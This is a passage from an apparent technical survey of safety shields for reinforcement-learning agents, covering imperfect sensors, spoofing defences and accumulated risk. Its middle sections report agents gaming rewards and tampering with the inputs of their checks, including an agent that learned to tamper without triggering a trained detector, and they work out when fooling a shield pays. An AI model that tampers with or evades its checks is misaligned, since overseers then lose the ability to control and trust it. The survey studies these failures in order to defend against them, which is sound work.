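and the system passes. If the agent then learns to keep the tank above 90 litres half the time, the rate falls to 49.5%, although the camera works as well as before at every level. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shielded agent and repeating the process, but they haven't shown that this would establish the guarantee.

### Bounding the error rates

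Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by estimating the errors separately for each state. They count how often the perception system produces each observation when the true state is s. This rate doesn't depend on how often the agent visits s, so it stays valid when the agent changes its behaviour. They compute a confidence interval for each rate, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did for transitions. Their method treats only perception as uncertain, so the designers must know the transition probabilities exactly.

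A belief gives each state a probability. Because the error rates are known only as intervals, the shield tracks a set of beliefs instead of one. It permits an action if, under every belief in the set, the probability that the action is safe is at least a threshold β.

Their small numerical example fits the tank well. Suppose the probability that the level is low enough to open the valve is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the camera system now reports "low". It makes this report with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the level is low enough and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is too high. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the level is low enough is

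p · w / (p · w + (1 − p) · v),

where p is the old probability and w and v are the probabilities of the report in the two cases. The least favourable values (p = 0.4, w = 0.7, v = 0.4) give 0.54, and the most favourable (p = 0.6, w = 0.9, v = 0.2) give 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield refuses to let the agent open the valve. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and permit it.

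With many states and steps, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute. Scarbro and Mangal replace it with a simpler, larger set defined only by a lower and an upper limit on each state's probability. This makes the shield more cautious than necessary but keeps the proof valid.

### One step and a whole run

Scarbro and Mangal prove a guarantee for single steps and another for runs, and the numbers differ greatly. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, each permitted action has a probability of at least β of being one that a shield with perfect perception would also have permitted. For a run of H steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only β^H, even when the actions permitted under perfect perception carry no risk of their own. (How small risks per step add up is a wider problem that also affects shields with perfect sensors.)

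The table compares the run guarantee for β = 0.95 with the share of 200 simulated runs that did not fail. The tasks are taxiing and a version of the maze of traps with uncertain error rates. Runs in which the agent got stuck count as not failing.

| Task | Steps | Guaranteed | Observed, error rates drawn at random | Observed, error rates chosen to cause failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 20 | 36% | 66% | 73% |
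| Maze | 25 | 28% | 94% | 92% |

The guarantee held in every case but was too weak to justify using the system. To guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.9974, and a shield that strict would leave the agent stuck much more often.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared several shields, each at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. These results are for error rates drawn at random, and the share of runs that finished safely is calculated from the other two figures.

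| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Taxiing: finished | Maze: failed | Maze: stuck | Maze: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1–2% | 98–99% | about 0% |
| One belief, from estimated rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Limits on all beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 8% | 86% | 6% |

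The belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues did about as badly in the maze as the shield without memory. In the taxiing task, it blocked almost every run from the start because it found no set of possible states from which the aircraft was certain to stay safe.

Using intervals led to fewer failures than using a single belief, and the difference is probably not due to chance in either task. But the aircraft still left its safe range in a quarter of the runs, so a better shield can't fully make up for poor perception. Where observations nearly identified the state, as in balancing a pole on a cart, all the shields performed about equally well. The version with a guarantee was too slow for that task, even though it had only 82 states.

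In a separate taxiing comparison, the conformal shield at its safest setting failed less often than the interval shield with limits on all beliefs (12.5% of runs against 32%), but it got stuck more often (85.5% against 46%). The comparison assumed that conditions stayed the same as during calibration.

### When the sensor itself changes

Using a separate error rate for each state protects against a change in the agent's behaviour. But a change in the sensor can still move the rates outside their intervals, as the new pump did with the tank's transitions. If limescale makes the gauge read 5 litres low, a true level of 96 litres always appears as 91, even if that error was rare in tests of the clean gauge.

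Persistent errors cause a less obvious problem because a POMDP assumes that, given the true state, the error in each observation is independent of earlier errors. Suppose the camera system reports "low" 90% of the time when the level is low enough and 10% of the time when it is too high, and the two cases are equally likely beforehand. One report of "low" raises the probability that the level is low enough to 90%. If the errors are independent, three such reports raise the odds to 9³ = 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%.

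But suppose the errors come from a fault that lasts all day and occurs on one day in ten. All three reports are then right or wrong together, so the opening still has only a 90% chance of being safe, but a shield with β = 0.95 would permit it. As with the mains pressure, the model is missing a variable, and intervals don't help. The designers need to add the fault as a hidden state, or install another sensor that is unlikely to fail at the same time.

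### Sensors that lie

Extra sensors also help against attackers who falsify readings. The agent itself might do this too, which raises further problems. Statistics about past errors are of little use against an attacker, who can choose whichever error does the most damage. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, therefore assume only that the attacker controls a fixed set of at most s of the system's p sensors. The attacker may know everything about the system and make those sensors report anything.

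Their defence has three steps:

1. A program goes through every possible group of p − s sensors. At least one group contains only honest sensors.
2. For each group, the program checks whether some state fits all the group's recent readings. If so, it adds that state to a list of plausible states.
3. The controller chooses a command that is safe for every state on the list.

The true state is always on the list of possible states because it fits the readings of the uncorrupted group of sensors. For a tank with several gauges that are accurate when uncorrupted, the results depend on how many the designers think could give false readings.

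| Readings | Gauges that may be lying | Plausible levels | May the agent open the valve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91, 96 | 1 | 91 or 96 | No |
| 91, 91, 96 | 1 | 91 | Yes |
| 91, 91, 96 | 2 | 91 or 96 | No |

If an attacker controls two of the three gauges and the designers planned for one, the shield accepts the false majority reading and the tank overflows. When an attacker controls s gauges, the tank needs 2s + 1 gauges for the program to identify the level with certainty. With s + 1 gauges, the program can still produce a finite list of possible levels, which may be enough to act safely.

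Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle with eight sensors, two each for position and velocity along each of two axes. An attacker controlled three sensors and used them to fake a physically consistent motion. The program found four plausible states and could not determine which was real, but the controller kept the vehicle inside its boundaries by choosing commands that were safe for all four.

The number of groups to check grows quickly, from 56 with eight sensors, three of them corrupted, to 125,970 with 20 sensors, eight of them corrupted. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too slow for large systems.

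### Testing the defence on a drone

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to a real drone. They built it into a safety filter, control engineering's version of a shield, which changes a command as little as possible to keep a system within safe limits. Real sensors are noisy, so each plausible state becomes a small region of states, and the filter must choose a command that is safe for every state in every region.

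The drone flew around a square circuit and had to stay inside a slightly larger square. The researchers falsified one reading of its position in four ways, first in a simulator and then in flight. The table shows the results with an ordinary safety filter.

| False reading | Simulator | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| A constant value | Left the square | Left the square |
| True position plus random noise | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
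| A fraction of the true position | Left the square | Left the square |
| True position plus a constant | Stayed inside | Left the square |

In the real flights, the constant added in the last row was three times as large. In the third row, the real drone's readings were a quarter of the true value, so at 12 metres from the centre it would appear to be 3 metres away. When the researchers switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its circuit. Tan and colleagues also cite research indicating that false readings can stop an ordinary filter from intervening at all.

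The flights show that the method can run fast enough to control a real drone, but they were an easy test of its main assumption. Although the drone carried two separate sets of sensors, the researchers duplicated the data from one set for these flights and falsified a copy in software. The unaltered copies therefore agreed perfectly, which readings from independent sensors never do. A radio signal that made both satellite receivers give false readings at once would break the assumption that only one reading is false.

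The proof also requires that, at every step, some command is safe for all the plausible states. The researchers say this is hard to verify in general, and their drone received a command to stop whenever the filter found no such command. In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to systems that linear equations describe poorly. Their guarantee also requires that the filter can always find a safe command, and they tested the filter on a simulated vehicle.

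### States that a network has learned

The methods so far need a list of states or physical variables that the readings refer to. An agent that learns from camera images may have neither. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) proposed *latent shielding*, in which the shield uses a world model that the agent has learned. The world model is a set of neural networks that compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that state will change after each action. Another network predicts whether a latent state violates the specification.

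Before each action, the shield simulates several possible futures and blocks the action if the share containing a violation exceeds a threshold. It then checks other actions, and if it finds no safe one, the agent acts at random. He and colleagues report fewer violations during training and test results comparable to those of earlier shields, but their method gives up the formal guarantee.

Even with a perfect world model, this check could miss a danger by chance. If an action leads to a violation 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 imagined futures contain none. Errors in the world model add to this risk. The network that predicts violations learns from recorded examples, so the agent has to break the rules during training before the shield can recognise a violation. An untrained network might also class every state as unsafe, which would stop the agent from collecting the data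 needed to correct it. For this reason, He and colleagues leave the shield off at the start of training, when the agent has the least experience.

The agent practises its task inside the world model that the shield uses to check its actions. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can squeeze through a gap, the agent may learn to go through it, and the shield will predict that doing so is safe. Training a separate model for the shield would make such shared mistakes less likely, though two models trained on the same images may still make the same errors.

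Better training can't make up for information that is missing from the images. If a closed tank looks the same whether the water is hot or lukewarm, the shield has to treat both temperatures as possible, as the set-based shields do. It will therefore sometimes block a harmless action.

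## Could the agent itself alter what the shield reads?

A learning agent can itself cause the shield to receive wrong labels. Faults and outside attackers cause wrong labels whether or not the agent benefits, but a learning agent tends to repeat whatever brought it more reward. If it gets more reward when the shield's labels are wrong, it will tend to act in ways that keep them wrong. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive or knowing that the shield exists.

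### Why a wrong label can pay

The shield decides which actions to permit from the label f(s) alone, and the agent picks the best of them. The most reward it can expect from state s is therefore

V(s) = max over a in Safe(f(s)) of Q(s, a),

where Safe(f(s)) is the set of actions the shield permits for that label, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a and then continuing as well as the shield allows.

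Suppose two states are identical except that in one, dirt on a lens gives the shield the wrong label, which permits everything the right label does plus one harmful action. V can't be lower in the state with the dirty lens, because adding an option never lowers a maximum. If the harmful action leads to more total reward than any other, V is higher there, and the best policy will give up some reward to reach that state.

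How much it will give up depends on the odds. Suppose the honest route pays 5. For a cost of 1, the agent can try to make the label wrong. With probability q the attempt succeeds, and the shield then permits a harmful action that pays 10. Otherwise the agent takes the honest route and still gets 5. Trying pays if

10q + 5(1 − q) − 1 > 5,

which means q > 0.2. In general, q must exceed the cost of trying divided by the difference between the harmful action's reward and the honest one's.

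| Change to the example | Trying pays when q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| One success keeps the label wrong for 20 tasks | 0.01 |
| The honest route pays 8 | 0.5 |
| The honest route pays 9 or more | Never |
| The harmful action pays only 4, because the reward counts the damage | Never |

If the agent can try as often as it likes, the threshold stays at 0.2, but harm becomes almost certain once q is above 0.2. With q = 0.3, an agent that keeps trying needs 3.3 attempts on average and ends up with about 6.7.

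A stricter shield can make tampering more attractive. The delivery drone earned a reward of 10 for flying through the gap, 8 for flying over the playground and 6 for flying over the canal. Suppose each tampering attempt subtracts 1 from the reward. If the shield forbids only the gap, tampering raises the drone's expected reward when q is above 0.5. If the designers approve only the canal, that threshold falls to 0.25.

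These thresholds describe the best policy, which a particular agent may never find. Suppose an agent explores at random, choosing from four moves at each step, and only one sequence of five moves makes the label wrong. The agent has a 99% chance of finding that sequence at least once in 5,000 tries. If the sequence has ten moves, the chance is about 0.5%. The shield won't stop the agent from finding the sequence, because each move looks harmless.

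### How an agent can bring about a wrong label

The most direct way for the agent to alter the shield's input is to change the sensor or its surroundings. A cleaning robot, for example, may throw up dust that blocks its own distance sensor.

The agent can also bring about conditions in which the sensor is already inaccurate. Suppose the hot water tank's gauge reads 5 litres low whenever the water is cold, and the agent earns more reward with a fuller tank. The agent controls only the valve, but it can learn to fill the tank in long bursts, which cool the water. The gauge then shows 93 litres when the tank holds 98, so the shield lets the valve open.

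Tests on randomly chosen states are as misleading here as they were for the camera system. Even if the gauge reads too high as often as too low in those tests, this agent has a reason to return to the situations that produce low readings and avoid the rest.

Finally, the agent may influence a representation it shares with the shield, such as the learned world model in He and colleagues' latent shielding. The researchers train the world model and the policy in separate phases, so the agent affects the model only through the data it collects. If the agent rarely encounters a certain kind of danger, the network that predicts violations gets few examples of it.

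He and colleagues also punish the agent whenever the shield predicts a violation or the environment reports one. If the network misses a danger, the agent is punished only if a violation occurs. The environment's reports therefore limit the incentive to exploit the network's errors, but only if they are correct and the agent cannot influence them.

### The delusion box

Theoretical work on this problem began with rewards. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them, and asked whether an agent would use it.

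In their argument about a reward-seeking agent, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the agent's estimated probability that it has such a box, and let r be the average reward it can earn without using one.

1. If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least p × 1, because a box would let it set its reward to the maximum.
2. If it doesn't try, it can expect at most r if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't, which makes pr + (1 − p).
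3. The first amount exceeds the second when p > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. One tries to make its observations match a goal, and another tries to predict its next observation. Both would use the box, which can show them a fulfilled goal or a perfectly predictable sequence. The third is designed to learn as much as possible about its environment and would not use the box consistently, because the box hides the environment.

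All four agents are idealised and have unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "arguments" rather than proofs, and Hibbard (2011) repeats this caveat in *Model-based Utility Functions*.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses d_s(r) for the reward an agent observes when the true reward is r. The distortion d_s depends on the state s, and so on the agent's earlier actions. The same notation can describe a shield, which receives d_s(ℓ) when the correct label is ℓ. If the sensor is working, d_s leaves the label unchanged.

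### From an action to a reward by way of the label

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses *causal influence diagrams* to find out whether a design gives an agent a reason to tamper. Squares in these diagrams represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the agent knows when it decides.

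An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. If there is no such path, there is no incentive. If there is one, there may or may not be an incentive, depending on the numbers. For a shielded agent, the path is

first action → condition of the sensor → label → action the shield lets through → next state → reward.

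Everitt and colleagues' second rule is that if an observation affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A camera that helps the agent find its way is an example. The rule doesn't cover a shield's label, because the label also affects the reward by determining which of the agent's proposed actions go through. The agent may therefore gain from a less accurate label.

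The same paper points out that an agent has less reason to corrupt an observation it also needs. If the agent and the shield share a camera, the agent blinds itself by covering the lens, but with separate cameras it can mislead the shield and still see where it is going. Designers who give the shield its own sensors to improve reliability therefore also remove a reason for the agent not to tamper with them.

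Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" only for changes to the relationship between the facts and the reading. An agent that only visits states where the reading is already misleading is "gaming" the checker. By this definition the tank's agent is gaming its shield, but this spills as much water as tampering would.

### A false reward and a false label

An agent benefits directly from a false reward. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. An agent that gives its shield a false label gains nothing until it uses that label to do something in the real world, so a car that had fooled its shield would keep driving, perhaps faster than before.

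An agent therefore has an incentive to mislead its shield only where the shield stops it from doing something that would bring more reward. A false reward can tempt any agent that isn't already getting the maximum. But misleading a shield may be harder to notice. Designers can see that something is wrong when an agent neglects its task to pursue false rewards, while an agent that has misled its shield may do the task better than before, as measured by the reward.

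### What agents have done in experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposes building test environments in which a delusion box is a natural part of the world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small one. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that puts it over its head sees only watered tomatoes. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

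Leike and colleagues trained two learning agents on this and other worlds where the reward and the hidden score differ. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores. The researchers acknowledge that the task may seem unfair, because the agent gets no information showing that the bucket isn't a sprinkler.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on a text version of the tomato world, without training them on the task. These are the average results.

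| Model | Reward for tomatoes that looked watered | Score for tomatoes that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the models benefited from the bucket, but this is weak evidence that they were seeking reward. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so a model could have walked into the bucket by accident. In another of these worlds, a Qwen model seemed to accept being switched off, but its written reasoning shows that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect.

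Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning, though not in the tomato world. In two worlds where the reward and the hidden score differ, the models showed no gap of this kind before training and a clear one afterwards. This is better evidence that optimising a reward can produce such behaviour.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to the argument about shields. Agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The program stored each reward as the distance between two blocks in the same world, and the agents could push the blocks. A standard agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected apples worth an average of 1.0. An agent that received its rewards directly averaged 14.8. It had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them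 in 6% of episodes, so accidents alone would produce a rate of about 6%.

None of these experiments included a formal shield, so none shows a learning agent tampering with such a shield's input. The evidence that an agent could do so is the argument from the maximum and the behaviour of agents that could influence their rewards in a similar way.

### Detecting tampering

An agent penalised for detected tampering can learn to tamper without being detected. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that it had not been trained on. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for behaviour that the detector rated as suspicious, and ended the episode when the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent eventually learned a more gradual way of moving the blocks. It tampered in 84% of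 episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.

The threshold example helps to explain this result. Suppose the agent loses a further F points whenever an attempt fails. Trying now pays if

q > (1 + F) / (5 + F).

A penalty of 3 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, and a penalty of 15 raises it to 0.8. No penalty raises it to 1, because the agent is penalized only when an attempt fails. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to look for methods that the detector misses.

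A better detector might use the knowledge inside the agent's own network. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test this idea. Each case has several measurements of one outcome, and in some cases all the measurements look good although the outcome is bad. One dataset consists of short programs that start with a diamond in a vault. Three checks cover the hardest object's hardness, the shiniest object's shine and the vault's printed description. Some programs remove the diamond but leave all three checks positive.

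The detector has to tell faked successes from real ones. It learns from simple cases, where the researchers know that no tampering occurs, and from harder ones, where it receives the measurements but no label showing whether they are accurate. One method trains it on cases where the measurements disagree, because tampering often falsifies only some of them.

Several methods beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets, though a detector trained on the true answers generally did better. No method made much progress on the fourth, which contains faulty programs that pass all their tests. Roger and colleagues built the fakes into the data instead of training an agent to produce them, so no agent was adapting to the detector. The experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows why such adaptation matters.

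### Keeping the sensors out of reach

If the agent can't affect the sensor at all, its actions can't cause a false label. This is realistic for the tank, whose agent can only open and close a valve, but less so for an agent with many abilities. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

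Isolation also doesn't stop an agent from moving to states where the sensor is wrong. To guard against this, the shield needs a bound on the sensor's error that holds in every state the agent can reach. With a bound of 5 litres, the tank's shield would forbid opening the valve at readings above 88. An agent could still cool the water so that the sensor reads 5 litres low, then open the valve at 93 litres instead of 88, but this would be harmless.

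### Independent measurements

The designers could also use several sensors and permit a risky action only if every sensor indicates that it is safe. Suppose the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each sensor it tries to fool, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability q.

| Sensors the agent must fool | Trying pays when q is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
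| 5 | Never |

With five sensors, the agent would lose as much by trying to fool them as it could gain by succeeding. The protection is weaker if one success lasts. If the labels stay wrong for 20 tasks, trying to fool all five sensors benefits the agent on average when q, the chance of fooling each one, is above 0.55. The protection also depends on the sensors failing separately. If steam from the tank fogs all five cameras at once, the agent needs only one attempt and the threshold is 0.2 again.

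Extra sensors also reduce performance somewhat. Suppose a shield blocks an action whenever any of its five sensors reports danger. If each sensor wrongly reports danger 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, the shield will block almost 10% of harmless actions.

### Giving the agent no credit for influencing the check

The last remedy leaves the agent able to tamper but removes the reward for doing so. Uesato and colleagues call their version "decoupled approval". At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's verdict.

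Suppose the supervisor gives 5 points to honest work and 0 to tampering, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that learns from the actions it carries out gets 10 for tampering and 5 for working. If the agent instead uses decoupled approval and currently tampers 30% of the time, tampering adds an average of 3 points to the score for either action. Honest work then scores 8 on average and tampering scores 3, so the difference is still 5, and the agent learns to work.

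In the apple experiment, agents using one version of this method tampered in 6% of episodes, the same as the rate of accidental tampering, and collected apples worth 13.7. Agents using the other version tampered in 12% and collected apples worth 11.9. Part of the improvement came from making the agents consider only the immediate verdict. Other agents that did this, but asked about the action they carried out, tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes. They tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for them.

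The proof assumes that tampering inflates every score equally. If it inflated only the score for tampering, an agent that tampered 60% of the time would see an average score of 6 for tampering and 5 for honest work, and would learn to tamper more. A false label is closer to this case because it changes the shield's decision on only some actions. The method also needs a supervisor that can judge an action's long-term effects. In the experiment, that supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, which designers of real systems often lack.

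Everitt and colleagues analyse a different approach, for agents whose reward function may change. The agent plans as if all its future actions will serve its current reward function, so changing the function doesn't make a plan more valuable to it. A shielded agent could likewise plan as if the shield will always receive the right label. In the threshold example, it would value an attempt to tamper at 5 − 1 = 4, which is less than 5 whatever q is, so it would never tamper.

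This agent would still take the harmful action if the label happened to be wrong. It would also need to predict what the shield would permit if the label were right. An agent that learns only from what actually happens to it can't make that prediction, because its experience includes the benefits of wrong labels.

The shield could instead read the agent's own beliefs about the state. Everitt and colleagues discuss this idea, which comes from Hibbard, in the context of reward functions. An agent that plans with its beliefs has a reason to keep them accurate, because false beliefs would lead to worse plans. But the designers would have to know how the agent represents its beliefs, and an update to its network could change that representation. If the shield misinterprets some belief states, the agent may learn to enter them.

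## How can actions that each pass the check add up to harm?

A run can end in harm even if the shield approves every action, the model is right and nobody tampers with the labels. The shield may look too few steps ahead or keep no record of the risks the agent has already taken, or the harm may depend on past events that the labels leave out.

Too little look-ahead is never a problem for a complete shield with a correct model, because its designers compute the winning region over runs of any length. Accumulated risk affects only probabilistic shields, since an absolute shield permits no risk. Missing history can cause both kinds to fail.

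### Too little look-ahead

Suppose a checker for the hot water tank tests only whether an action could cause a violation within the next second. It lets the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because the level can reach at most 99 in that time. The wear rule then keeps the valve open for two more seconds. If the level reaches 99, no acceptable action is left, because leaving the valve open could raise the level to 101 litres and closing it breaks the wear rule.

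| How far ahead the checker looks | Highest level at which the agent may open the valve |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 97 litres |
| 2 seconds | 95 litres |
| 3 seconds | 93 litres |
| Any longer | 93 litres |

A tank that holds 99 litres and has a valve that must stay open is already in a dangerous state, meaning that the environment can force a violation from there, even though none has occurred yet. A check with a short horizon treats such a state as safe if the violation would occur beyond that horizon.

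The backward computation of the winning region shows how much look-ahead is enough. Each round extends the look-ahead by one step, so once a round finds no new dangerous states, extending it further changes nothing. For the tank's overflow rule, three seconds are enough because the agent can always close the valve after that.

Heavier and faster systems need a checker that looks further ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens. The train from the discussion of adaptive shields at first needed 400 metres and 40 seconds to stop. A checker that looks ten seconds ahead lets it coast until only about 180 metres of track are left, because until then the train can still avoid passing the end of the track *within ten seconds*. By that point, it no longer has enough room to stop.

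In the Pac-Man experiments of Jansen and colleagues, looking ten steps ahead was not enough against three or four ghosts. The shielded agent won 40% of its training games against two ghosts but only 7% against three. The mazes also differed in size, which may have contributed to the drop, but the researchers attribute it to the short look-ahead.

A longer horizon takes more computing time. Jansen and colleagues' model of one maze had roughly 10¹² states even after they removed everything irrelevant to safety. The ten-step shield took about ten minutes to compute for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest.

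Designers can sometimes avoid looking further ahead by using a better test at the end of a short horizon. The train's shield examines only one control cycle, but it also checks that the train could still stop afterwards. This makes the check complete if the guaranteed braking rate is right, because a train that can still stop is not in a dangerous state. The test requires a formula for stopping distance, and there is no equivalent formula for a maze full of ghosts.

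### Small risks that add up

A probabilistic shield can look as far ahead as necessary and still let the agent exceed the permitted risk. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a small MDP in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action A and a risky action B. The specification limits the probability of a violation within four steps to at most 0.1, and any policy that takes B at most once satisfies it.

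Suppose that B causes a violation with probability 0.1 each time and that A is harmless. The shield assumes the safest possible continuation, in which the agent takes only A after B, so it calculates the risk of B as

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1,

and the shield permits it. If the run survives, the agent is in the same position as before, so the shield's calculation gives the same answer and it permits B again.

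| Times the agent takes B | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |
| 4 | 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344 |

An agent that earns more from B than from A and isn't penalised for violations will learn to take B at every step. Its risk is then more than three times the limit, even though the shield checked every action and correctly confirmed that a safe continuation existed.

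The survey considers three rules for an agent that asks to take B in the second step:

- Permit B, since the agent can still satisfy the limit from here by taking A from now on.
- Permit B only if the agent did not take it in the first step.
- Never permit B.

The survey permits B, arguing that a ban generally leads to situations where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist. Shields that take earlier risks into account tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they refuse actions because of risks the agent has already survived. Permitting B is also consistent with absolute shields, which allow any action after which the agent *can* still be safe. The survey acknowledges that the agent may then take B every time and violate the specification.

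Their choice is reasonable for a designer who only wants the agent always to have a safe way forward. Once the agent has survived one use of B, it faces the same risks as it did at the start, and the past risk can no longer cause harm. But a limit of 0.1 on the whole run applies to the total risk, measured from the start. If a regulator accepts 100 violations in 1,000 runs, a shield that permits B four times in each run will cause about 344. Ignoring the risks an agent has already survived doesn't lower that number, because it includes the runs that did not survive.

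Jansen and colleagues discuss a stricter test, which assumes that the agent makes the worst possible choices after the current action. In the example, this test rejects even A in the first step, because the agent could then take B three times and reach a risk of 0.271. The shield then has no action left to permit, a danger the researchers mention.

Brorholt and colleagues leave accumulated risk out of their adaptive shield to keep the computation tractable. In the worst case, an agent could take the permitted 5% risk at every step, which would give it only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 steps. In their experiments near the gravity well, however, a shield built on the true probabilities kept the share of unsafe episodes just under 5%. A memoryless shield may therefore work well if the agent has little reason to keep taking risks, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

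### Keeping a violation budget

The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the risk of a whole run by keeping a violation budget, the probability of a violation still allowed for the rest of the run. The budget y starts at the permitted limit p. With each action, the agent also proposes a new budget v(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield permits the proposal if

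max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y,

where the sum runs over all next states, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that the environment might follow. If the designers know the probabilities exactly, this set has only one member. In words, the average of the new budgets must not exceed the old one, even in the worst case. (If the agent chooses at random between several actions, the condition applies to the average over those actions.)

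Each v(s′) must also be at least β(s′), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can guarantee from s′ in the worst case. A run that has already broken the specification has β = 1, so its budget is 1. This is enough to show why the limit holds:

1. The budget starts at p or less.
2. On average it never rises, so the average budget over all possible runs is still at most p at any later time.
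3. Every run that has broken the specification has a budget of 1, and no budget is negative.
4. The probability that a run has broken the specification is therefore at most p.

In the survey's example, p is 0.1 and B leads to a violation with probability 0.1. Let v be the budget if the run survives. The shield permits B only if

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.1,

which requires v = 0. After one use of B the remaining budget is zero, and the shield permits only A.

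With a larger limit, some budget remains. The table shows the most the agent can have left after surviving each use of B.

| Limit for the run | After one use | After two uses | After three uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | B blocked | B blocked |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.012 | B blocked |
| 0.3 | 0.222 | 0.136 | 0.040 |

With a limit of 0.2, the first use of B leaves a budget of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. This is slightly more than 0.2 − 0.1 because the agent can use the rest of the budget only in the 90% of runs that survive. Surviving a risk therefore restores a little of the budget, but much less than a memoryless shield in effect restores.

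An empty budget never traps the agent. Because each new budget is at least β(s′), the agent can always continue with its safest action.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on earlier work with known probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that restricts the agent in an enlarged MDP, whose states include extra information about safety, so the agent can keep its best safe policy. *ProSh* (2025) sets a budget for expected cost instead of probability, which also suits harms of different sizes.

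*ProSh* discounts costs, so later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a cost of 1 that is certain to occur at step 230 counts as 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.099, which a budget of 0.1 would allow. Designers who want the same protection late in a run as early on have to choose a discount factor very close to 1 or limit the undiscounted total instead.

### Risks on paths the agent did not take

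The agent has to propose budgets for all possible next states, including those that never occur. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive if it instead relies only on a record of the risks along the path the agent actually takes.

Their proof uses a five-state MDP, and the same argument works for a delivery drone. Suppose the wind is equally likely to carry the drone to the north or the south side of a building. Each side has a risk-free detour and a shortcut with a 0.2 probability of a crash, and the crash risk for the whole run may not exceed 0.1. A drone that takes the shortcut on only one side, whether north or south, has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is acceptable. A drone that takes the shortcut whichever side it reaches has a risk of 0.2, which exceeds the limit.

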